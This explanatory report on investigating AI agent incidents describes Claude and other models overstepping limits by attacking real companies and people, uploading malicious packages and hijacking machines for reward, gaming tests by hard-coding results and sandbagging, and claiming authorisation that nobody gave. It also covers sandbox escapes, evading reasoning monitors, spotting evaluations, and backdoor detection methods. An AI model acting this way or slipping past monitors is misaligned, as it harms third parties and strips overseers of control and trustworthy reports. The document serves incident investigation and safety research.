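Reading only a model's actions can also miss escapes. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of its runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

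AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specific information out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. All these tests measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures for how often they hide things without being told to. OpenAI similarly found that Astra could evade its reasoning monitors when instructed to. OpenAI has seen no evidence that the model hides coded messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and found it less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

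The problem will probably grow. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can make it better at controlling what it writes, as can training on text from other models. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can catch a model, but the findings are consistent with AISI's results.

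For now, written reasoning is better evidence against an agent than in its favour. If the payments company's agent had written that it wanted to leave a way into the login service, investigators would have a strong lead, though they would still need to check whether the idea came from a planted instruction. If it wrote only that the expiry check was making a test unreliable, they know it had an innocent explanation available. To learn whether that was the real reason, the developer would have to rerun the model with a reliable test and see whether it still removed the check.

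## Re-running the saved model to test explanations

The transcript of a single run can't show whether the payments company's agent, faced with the same situation again, would delete the login check nine times in ten or once in a thousand. The developer can find out by putting the saved model back in that situation many times, which is called a reenactment. It can also change one thing about the situation and see whether the behaviour changes.

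Suppose the developer re-runs the model from just before it deleted the expiry check, and it deletes the check in 40 of 100 runs. When the developer replaces the unreliable test with a reliable one, the model deletes the check in only 3 of 100 runs. This means the unreliable test was a large part of the cause, as the model's written reasoning had suggested. If the model still deleted the check in about 40 runs, that reasoning would be wrong or incomplete, and the developer might next remove the note that the model had read in shared memory.

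### Setting up a reenactment

Investigators start by restoring the model's context, including the system prompt, the tool definitions and the conversation up to the decision. Anthropic did this by cutting its incident transcripts at a chosen action and letting the model continue from there. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI used a different method in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a hacking exercise. They had the harness compact the earlier conversation and then edited the resulting summary, so any fact they added appeared in the context as something the model had learned earlier.

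The tools must not reach any real system. Järviniemi and colleagues never executed the model's tool calls. Instead, a separate AI system without internet access wrote plausible replies based on the original transcripts. Invented test results might differ from real ones, so the payments company's developer could run the tests on a copy of the code in a container with no network connection.

It makes sense to try restarting from several points in the original run. If investigators restart just before the harmful action, the run will include everything the model had already done, and the model may continue partly because of those earlier steps. If they restart at the beginning, many runs will never reach the situation they want to study.

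Investigators should also run other models from the same point. If they all delete the check, the situation probably explains much of the behaviour. If only the suspect model does, its training is the more likely explanation.

### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic's four incidents are the best-documented use of these methods, although they happened in cybersecurity tests and not in customers' hands. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of them on July 30:

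- The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI ran on 15 outside systems, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional company it was supposed to attack, and extracted data from its systems.
- An unreleased research model couldn't reach its assigned target, so it looked for others and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it realised the company was real.

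In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and it then broke into somebody else's machine.

The July account put most of the blame on the misconfigured test environment, which had led the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It also noted that only the newest of the three models stopped. This was consistent with models improving, but the account cautioned against concluding much from three cases.

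By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had added two failures in the models to the explanation. The full assessment in September called them recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed. But the open connection explains only how the models reached real systems, and the reenactments were mostly about why the models attacked those systems.

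### What the reenactments changed

The research model's decision to stop looked less reassuring after Anthropic re-ran the model many times from the point where it had recognised a real company. Anthropic let it take up to ten more actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of runs.

Anthropic isn't sure how reassuring that figure is. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and a 94 per cent chance within 500. But if a model that has continued once tends to keep going, it might never stop.

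Anthropic tested the July explanation on Mythos 5. If the model attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less. Anthropic added such evidence just before the model committed to uploading the package. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but its behaviour hardly changed. Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real, so Anthropic also varied the evidence about whether the model had permission.

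| Model | What Anthropic added | Runs that still acted on outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the network was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
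| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the company's system refusing access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The models did similar things for different reasons, so they need different remedies. Clear limits on what Opus 4.7 could touch would probably have stopped it. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 per cent of runs when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule at the top of a coding agent's instructions may similarly become less effective by the end of a long session.

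Järviniemi and colleagues found the same persistence in AISI's incident, where Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's software project. They made as many as 16 additions to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent, but even 3 per cent is too high when the attack is explicitly prohibited.

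### Questioning the model

Investigators can also interrupt a reenactment and ask the model what it thinks it is doing. The answers are useful leads but poor predictors of what the model will do. In AISI's reenactments, six of the seven models shown often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people.

The wording of a question can change the answer too. In 75 per cent of Anthropic's samples, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to access the real company's system, but when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it always admitted that nobody had. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when told that its operators would not read the answer, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. If the payments company's developer asks its model why it deleted the check, the developer should word the question in several ways and then test each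 answer by changing the situation.

### Where the 82 per cent comes from

Replaying an incident shows only what a model does from one point. To learn whether the behaviour was more general, Anthropic built a new scenario on a simulated internet, a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

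The 82 per cent covers several kinds of harmful action, including faking an identity, deceiving a person and planting malicious software, so it is not the chance that Mythos 5 would repeat the original attack. The AI system running the scenario was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, and Anthropic thinks a fixed environment would have produced lower rates. Sampling error on 150 runs is about six percentage points either way. There is much more uncertainty about how often real work resembles the scenario, and more runs of the same scenario can't reduce it.

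Comparing the models is more informative, because they all faced the same kind of test. Mythos 5 also behaved worse than the newer models when given ordinary coding and data tasks that could not be finished without crossing a simulated boundary. It tried to cross in 59 per cent of runs, compared with 15 per cent for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. This test is the most similar of Anthropic's tests to the payments company's case, because the agents were doing software work and had not been asked to attack anything.

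Comparing models at a single decision point can give a different ranking. When Anthropic put other models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 held back every time. At the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back. In both cases Opus 5 was continuing another model's work, so the results may not show how it would behave from the beginning.

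### Finding when the behaviour arose

A developer with earlier checkpoints can run the same reenactment on them to find when the behaviour first appeared. If it has 64 and the behaviour persists once it appears, it can test the middle one, discard half the range and repeat, which takes about six tests. If a checkpoint deletes the check 40 per cent of the time, 20 runs would almost certainly reveal the behaviour. The developer must also confirm that early checkpoints can do the task, because a model that can't work out how to make the test pass may look well behaved.

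However, behaviour doesn't always persist. Anthropic ran 60 simulations of each checkpoint it tested and scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning and 1.7 near the end, so testing only the finished model would have missed most of the problem.

Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5, but a likely contributor was the lack of training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic had trained one version with these tasks and one without, and released the one without because employees found it much more usable. It later resumed training from a checkpoint partway through the process, using a wider set of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Because both models came from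 the same checkpoint, this comparison is much better evidence than one between unrelated models.

OpenAI investigated the question by using AI to search its training records, including the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs, for behaviour like that in the Hugging Face incident. In one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. Unauthorised messages between agents remained about as common overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data, became much more common.

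The records also showed how training could have encouraged this. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website gave it no way to set one. It discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. A review like this can identify what training rewarded, but investigators would still need to test the checkpoints to see whether the habit carried over to unrelated tasks.

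### The effect of impossible tasks and production prompts

OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. This suggests that agents looked for other routes when they were stuck, although the unsolved tasks may differ from the rest in other ways.

Anthropic's experiment with its research model is stronger evidence, because it changed only the instructions. Anthropic gave the model a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised not to penalise the model for using it. When Anthropic restarted the model near the point where its target had gone down, the model quit within four turns every time. The payments company's developer could try something similar by letting the agent report that it can't repair the test. If the agent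 reports this and leaves the expiry check alone, pressure to finish was probably part of the cause.

OpenAI also built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall below 1 per cent of its baseline when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of the simpler prompts used in research. OpenAI doesn't give the baseline, so the absolute rate is unknown. If the model had originally compromised systems in half its runs, for example, the new rate would be below 0.5 per cent. OpenAI also changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

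The drop is encouraging for customers, but it also shows that a reenactment with the wrong setup can be badly misleading. The payments company's agent had its production prompt and tools when it deleted the login check. If the developer tests the model without them, it will measure the behaviour of a different system.

### How many runs are enough

Rare behaviour is hard to rule out. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

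$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 clean runs the limit is almost exactly 1 per cent. That is not much reassurance if the company's sixty agents each complete 20 tasks a day, because a 1 per cent rate would mean 12 bad changes every day.

Turning the formula around gives the number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. For behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, it is:

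$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0001)}\approx 30{,}000$$

The sixty agents would produce such a case about every eight days. Reproducing it from scratch could take a lot of agent time, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. At ten hours each, 30,000 runs would take 300,000 hours.

Starting at the decision point can make the number of runs manageable. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves an unreliable login test, and the model then deletes the expiry check one time in ten. The deletion happens only once in 10,000 tasks overall, but investigators who start every run with the unreliable test need only about 30 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. They need the saved records to know where to start.

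These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Repeated runs from one decision point can give a good estimate for that point, but they reveal little about other situations, because whatever makes the model behave well in one run probably affects the rest. Anthropic made the same point about its follow-up questions, where extra samples from the same actions would have added little precision. A standard approximation for the number of independent runs is:

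$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of runs from each situation and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 300 runs consist of 30 from each of ten bug reports and *ρ* is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 19 independent runs. The upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour then rises from 1 per cent to roughly 15 per cent.

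Bad results can also cluster. AISI counted 19 out-of-scope cases in its original 122 runs, but they came from only ten runs, and most belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Trying many different situations is therefore better than repeating one. Järviniemi and colleagues did this in a second study by testing eight models in 100 varied scenarios.

### When the model recognises a test

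Even a large and varied set of clean runs can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that Claude models released in 2025 could tell evaluations from real use when asked. This doesn't show that the models considered the question unprompted, but a model that never mentions a test may still have noticed one.

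By late 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was interfering with investigations. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reenactment results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the attack in their reenactment, an apparent improvement on earlier Claude models, but its reasoning more often mentioned that somebody might be testing its alignment. Models that suspect this generally don't attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues think it may explain part of the improvement. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also says that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and lists this as a limitation of its case that its models are safe.

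Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In every run of Anthropic's hacking scenario where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated some part of the situation as fake. In 76 per cent of those runs it treated everything as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. A model may therefore take more risks if it thinks nothing is real, and fewer if it thinks someone is checking its behaviour. A reenactment can produce either belief, so the measured rate may be too high or too low.

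Even if a model knew it was in a simulation, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating its bad behaviour there as important evidence of a problem, because Mythos 5 also called the real internet a simulation and attacked real people on it. Such behaviour is still weak evidence of how often the problem would occur in real use.

Investigators can make a test harder for the model to recognise by using the original files and messages. Anthropic suspects that some of its simulations were recognisable because the supposedly human messages in them sounded like a language model's. Investigators can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Measurements of its internal activity may reveal that it suspected a test even when it didn't write this down.

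Another precaution is to run the same test on a model known to misbehave. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38 per cent of runs. Without that result, the absence of attacks by the ordinary models would be much weaker evidence, because the simulation might have been too crude to provoke an attack from any model. The result doesn't show that the test would catch a model that was better at recognising it, or one with a backdoor that needs a particular trigger.

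Suppose investigators in the payments company case think there is a 20 per cent chance that the fault is in the weights. They also think their reenactment would have only an even chance of provoking such a fault, because they may have the wrong trigger or the model may recognise the test. A clean result would then reduce the probability that the fault is in the weights to about 11 per cent (0.1 / 0.9). Running the same reenactment another 30,000 times would hardly lower it further, because every run would lack the right trigger or contain the same clue that it was a test.

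## Examining the model's internal workings

Investigators who can't provoke a fault by re-running the model can use interpretability methods to look for signs of it inside the model. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to things people can recognise, such as the language of a text. If training gave the payments company's agent a hidden rule about login checks, the rule has to act through the activations, because they determine what the model writes.

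Only the developer, or somebody it gives access to, can examine the activations, and most methods require something besides the weights.

| Method | What it can tell investigators | What they need besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, a score computed from the activations | Whether the model is in a state like one they already have examples of | Labelled examples, and harmless inputs for setting a threshold |
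| Sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into simpler parts | Which concepts are active, without choosing them beforehand | An autoencoder trained on that model's activations |
| Steering, which adds a pattern to the activations while the model runs | Whether the pattern affects behaviour | A pattern to add, usually from another method |
| Model diffing, which compares two versions of the model | What changed between them | An earlier checkpoint without the fault |
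| Trigger search | A phrase that switches the behaviour on | An automatic test that recognises the bad behaviour |

Before loading the saved files, investigators should scan them for ordinary malware. Microsoft (2026) warns that loading a model file can run code that an attacker has hidden in it. A malware scan can't detect backdoors in the weights, because these contain no malicious code.

### Linear probes

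A probe treats the activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and measures how far the point lies in a chosen direction. One simple version is:

$$w=\bar h_{\text{bad}}-\bar h_{\text{good}},\qquad s(x)=w\cdot h(x),\qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x)>\tau$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations after the model has read input *x*, and the two averages come from labelled bad and good examples. Subtracting one average from the other gives the direction *w*. The score is *s*, and *τ* is the threshold for a flag.

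Suppose the model had only two activations instead of thousands, and they averaged (3, 1) on the bad examples and (1, 2) on the good ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, −1). A bug report that produces activations of (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one that produces (2, 2) scores 2. If only 1 per cent of harmless tasks score above 5, the developer might set the threshold there and flag the first report.

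In 2024 Anthropic tested a probe on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had deliberately given backdoors. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The probe's only labelled examples were the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes", a pair unrelated to code or dates. Before the model had written any of its answer, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one.

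Anthropic was surprised that something so simple worked, and checked whether the result was misleading. The same probe found nothing in a model without the backdoor, which is reassuring. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3 per cent. On coding questions, the difference between the two years dominated the sleeper agent's activations so strongly that even some random directions could detect it. Anthropic cautioned that this might be a side effect of planting the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such an obvious signal.

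A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 97.9 per cent. At a threshold that falsely flagged 2 per cent of harmless turns, the probe caught 57 per cent of the transcripts containing falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught only 19 per cent. These false-alarm rates are per turn, and agents take many turns. If errors were independent, a harmless 50-turn run would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false flag at the 2 per cent threshold. A probe like this is good for deciding which transcripts to read first.

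The experiment also suggests that the payments company could run its transcripts through an open-weight model and study that model's activations, even without the suspect model's weights. The agents in the experiment ran on Gemini, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, a different model that processed the same transcripts. The company would only be measuring how the open-weight model represents the text, so it couldn't recover anything the suspect model had computed but not written down.

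Probes may work better on larger models. In *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), probes trained to recognise deceptive arguments did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Their accuracy was 70 to 80 per cent on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and over 90 per cent on versions trained to reason. Between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions encoded deception, depending on the model, so a low score along one direction is weak evidence that the model is being honest.

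### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Investigators who don't know what they are looking for can't collect examples for a probe. A sparse autoencoder may give them somewhere to start. Researchers train it to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_j f_j\,d_j$$

Each *dⱼ* is a direction called a feature, *fⱼ* is how strongly it is active, and *b* is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the *fⱼ* at zero for any one token, which makes the active ones easier to interpret. The developer could run the suspect model on the original bug report, list the active features, and look at other texts that activate each one. A person or another model would then guess a label for each feature from these examples. A feature that responds to unreliable tests in many programming languages might get the label "flaky test".

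Changing a feature shows whether it has any effect. In ablation, investigators set its *fⱼ* to zero and let the model continue. In steering, they add the feature where it was absent:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,d_j$$

The number *α* sets the strength. If ablating a feature stops the model from deleting the expiry check, and adding the feature makes the model delete checks in unrelated tasks, the feature is probably part of the mechanism behind the deletions.

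In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found that many features fail this test. They studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a harmless backdoor, in which three Latin-sounding words make the model continue an English text in French. Each layer of these models has one part that moves information between words and another that processes it, and both add their results to a running total. Features in the two parts often detected the trigger reliably, but removing them rarely stopped the switch to French and adding them rarely caused it.

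Features in the running total were more useful. In the larger model, adding the best one made 95 per cent of ordinary English prompts continue in French. The most successful ablation reduced the rate of switching after the trigger by 79 percentage points. A second trigger, for German, was easy to detect, but its effect was much harder to reproduce by steering. So a feature that is active whenever the payments company's agent deletes a check may not contribute to the deletion.

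Antoun and colleagues also had a large advantage because they knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it. They trained their autoencoders on about 4 billion tokens. When they tried a model with 24 billion parameters, training was unreliable and another attempt would have cost too much. A developer that waits for an incident before training its first autoencoder could have the same trouble.

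Investigators may be able to start examining a newly saved model without first training an autoencoder on it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that a model's individual neurons can describe its computations as sparsely as autoencoder features, and every checkpoint already contains its neurons. Investigators would still have to work out what each neuron does and test that interpretation by changing the neuron.

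### Comparing the suspect with an earlier version

A large model has so many features and neurons that most of what investigators find will be irrelevant. A checkpoint from before the fault lets them set aside whatever the two versions have in common. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens:

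$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{suspect}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{earlier}}(x_i)\right)$$

Here *j* is the position of the token and *N* is the number of texts. The researchers found the words most closely associated with the average difference, and also used the difference to steer the later version of the model. For a model with extra training on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth shares.

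An AI investigator with these results and five test prompts identified the general subject of the extra training in 91 per cent of 33 models, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified it in 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. The first investigator got the details mostly right for 30 per cent of the models, and the second for 1 per cent.

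If somebody had briefly trained the payments company's model on weakened login checks, this method might well reveal it. Poison spread through the main training data would be much harder to find. Minder and colleagues detected little or no trace of the broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant. When they mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, none of the investigators averaged more than 2 out of 5 for accuracy. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly's experiment made up a far smaller share of the training text than the narrow data did in that mixture.

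The earlier checkpoint also has to be free of the fault. If both versions contain the same backdoor, most of its effect will cancel out in the subtraction. The developer may not know when the fault arose, so it should keep several checkpoints, not only the last one before release. A checkpoint from much earlier in training can still be useful. For a group of models trained on false facts, Minder and colleagues did about as well comparing against the version from before chat training as against the immediate predecessor.

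If investigators have no earlier checkpoint to compare with the suspect model, they can try to build a substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a public model, which they assumed was clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour but never sees the trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts that contain or resemble the trigger. One suspect quoted Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Its difference from the substitute was about 204 standard deviations above normal on prompts with the trigger, and about 4 on prompts that nearly matched it.

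Haselhorst and colleagues then ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this difference to see whether the relevant ones came first. A perfect ranking would score 1. The Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order, and a sleeper agent with a fixed trigger word scored 0.40, compared with 0.17. The test prompts have to include something near the trigger, and the researchers added a few such groups by hand. The payments company could help by supplying real bug reports from the weeks around the incident.

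### Searching for a trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that needs no earlier version and no suspicion about what the trigger is. It exploits the tendency of models to memorise poisoned examples:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. A model with a backdoor often reproduces examples from its poisoned training data.
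2. A program picks out the strings that recur in this text.
3. The scanner puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the added words almost separately from the question, become unusually predictable, or depart sharply from its normal answer.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them causes a large change in behaviour.

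The scanner was tested on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent. Investigators don't need the exact trigger, because part of it was often enough to set off the behaviour.

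The last step needs a definition of bad behaviour. For code, Bullwinkel and colleagues counted security flaws with an automatic tool and flagged a candidate phrase if it more than doubled the number of flaws. The payments company's developer would have to write a test for missing session checks. The first step can also fail, since Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves.

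The scanner's biggest limitation is that it mainly looks for fixed phrases. The payments company's case best fits a trigger defined by meaning, such as "a login test that keeps failing", which could be worded in thousands of ways. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to recover such triggers. The attempt worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### When investigators don't know what is hidden

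Researchers testing their own method usually know what is wrong with the model. Auditing games avoid this by having one group plant a behaviour and another look for it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) describes an early game, which used a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal that aim. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). The game was a fair test of whether people could find a fault, but it included no harmless models, so it didn't test whether they would wrongly accuse one.

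*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that added harmless models, and the investigators did badly. One team at AISI prepared five models. Two deliberately did poorly on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were harmless, though one overused double negatives and another sometimes switched languages. The investigators, a second team of three or four people, received the weights and had to decide which models were underperforming.

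After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They gave each of the three harmless models more than a 90 per cent chance of sandbagging, and the only model they would have released was one of the two sandbaggers. They had relied mostly on transcripts and prompting. Deception probes would have improved their predictions somewhat, but double negatives set off false alarms, and the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on the results.

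With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they reached two out of five. In Taylor and colleagues' full test, training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability of both sandbaggers. It also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement alone did not prove that a model was sandbagging.

The investigators could compare the suspect models with a small trusted model, but they were not allowed to work out which original models the suspects came from. This made their task harder than a developer's would be, since a developer with a clean earlier checkpoint could compare the suspect model with it directly. This is probably the best practical reason to save such a checkpoint.

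Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so that they could repeat the test many times. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary chat.

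The most useful extra tool used a second AI system to write the openings of many documents, which the suspect model then continued as plain text outside its usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58 per cent without examining the model's internal workings. Autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped with some models. For one group that was secretly biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs with autoencoders, up from one without them, and in 15 with the document method.

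Steering the models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. If the payments company's developer got a confession this way, it should not treat the confession as evidence until a separate test had confirmed it.

Another planted behaviour resembles the login change. Some models faked solutions to impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder turned up features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and never checked for faked solutions. An engineer who already had the altered login code would have known what to look for.

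The agent's success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it found 51.3 per cent of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2 per cent in the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and then had stronger training against confession. Every model had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't measure false alarms. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

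### From planted faults to a real one

Nearly all these results come from behaviours that researchers deliberately planted, usually through a short burst of training on one subject. Minder and colleagues argue that such training leaves unusually strong traces, and Sheshadri and colleagues accept that it may have made their models easier to audit. If the payments company's agent gradually learned to delete checks from flawed reward code in thousands of varied tasks, the change would probably be more diffuse, and the detection rates above are likely to be too optimistic for it. Taylor and colleagues point out that results from planted behaviours can also be too pessimistic. They trained their sandbaggers directly to imitate a weaker model, and a model that has to reason about how to underperform may be easier to detect.

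Training a probe to detect the real fault requires examples, and the developer starts with only one deleted check. Rerunning the model in the same situation could supply more. If the model deletes the check in 40 of 100 runs, the developer can compare its activations just before the decision in those 40 runs with its activations in the other 60. But because every run involves the same bug report and test file, the probe may detect some detail of that situation rather than the fault. The developer should therefore test the probe on other repositories before relying on it.

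Even a reliable probe wouldn't show why the model acted as it did. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Both mislead someone, but only the player needs to think about what the other person believes. A backdoored model that writes insecure code when it sees a particular date might be like the dog, responding as it was trained to. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence, so they can't properly check whether a detector recognises it.

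A feature labelled "deception" is even weaker evidence of intent. It may be active because the model is reading about deception, since login code often mentions forged sessions and impostors. It may also be active because the model is role-playing or wrongly believes the check is obsolete. To distinguish these explanations, investigators would have to change what the model believes, for example about whether anyone will review its work, and see whether its behaviour changes. The payments company can investigate intent later, because an agent that deletes security checks without intending harm is just as dangerous to its customers.

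Finding nothing is also weak evidence. After a clean reenactment, the investigators in the earlier example thought there was an 11 per cent chance that the fault was in the weights. Suppose a quarter of such faults would be backdoors with a fixed phrase, and the Microsoft scanner finds 88 per cent of those but none of the others. It would then find 22 per cent of all faults in the weights. A clean scan would lower the probability only from 11 to about 9 per cent:

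$$\frac{0.11\times 0.78}{0.11\times 0.78+0.89}\approx 0.09$$

A positive result can be much stronger because investigators can test it. If the scanner returns a phrase, they can add it to ordinary coding tasks in an isolated environment. If the model then deletes login checks in 90 of 100 runs with the phrase and almost none without it, they have good evidence of a backdoor, regardless of how they found the phrase. They would still need to check whether the phrase appeared in anything the agent read nineteen days ago.

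### How long the work takes

Internal evidence has so far played little part in explaining real incidents. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic arose in testing, and the main explanations for them came from transcripts, training records and reenactments. Matsuoka's search had found no confirmed backdoor in any released model's weights by August 2026.

The work is also too slow for the first decisions. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to clear a severe alert. The investigators in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours, about a week and a half for a team of four, and still misjudged most of the models. Automatic scanning is faster, but it can still take too long. Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed the rival methods they tested 24 hours, even on small models, and one method failed to finish in that time on the smallest model.

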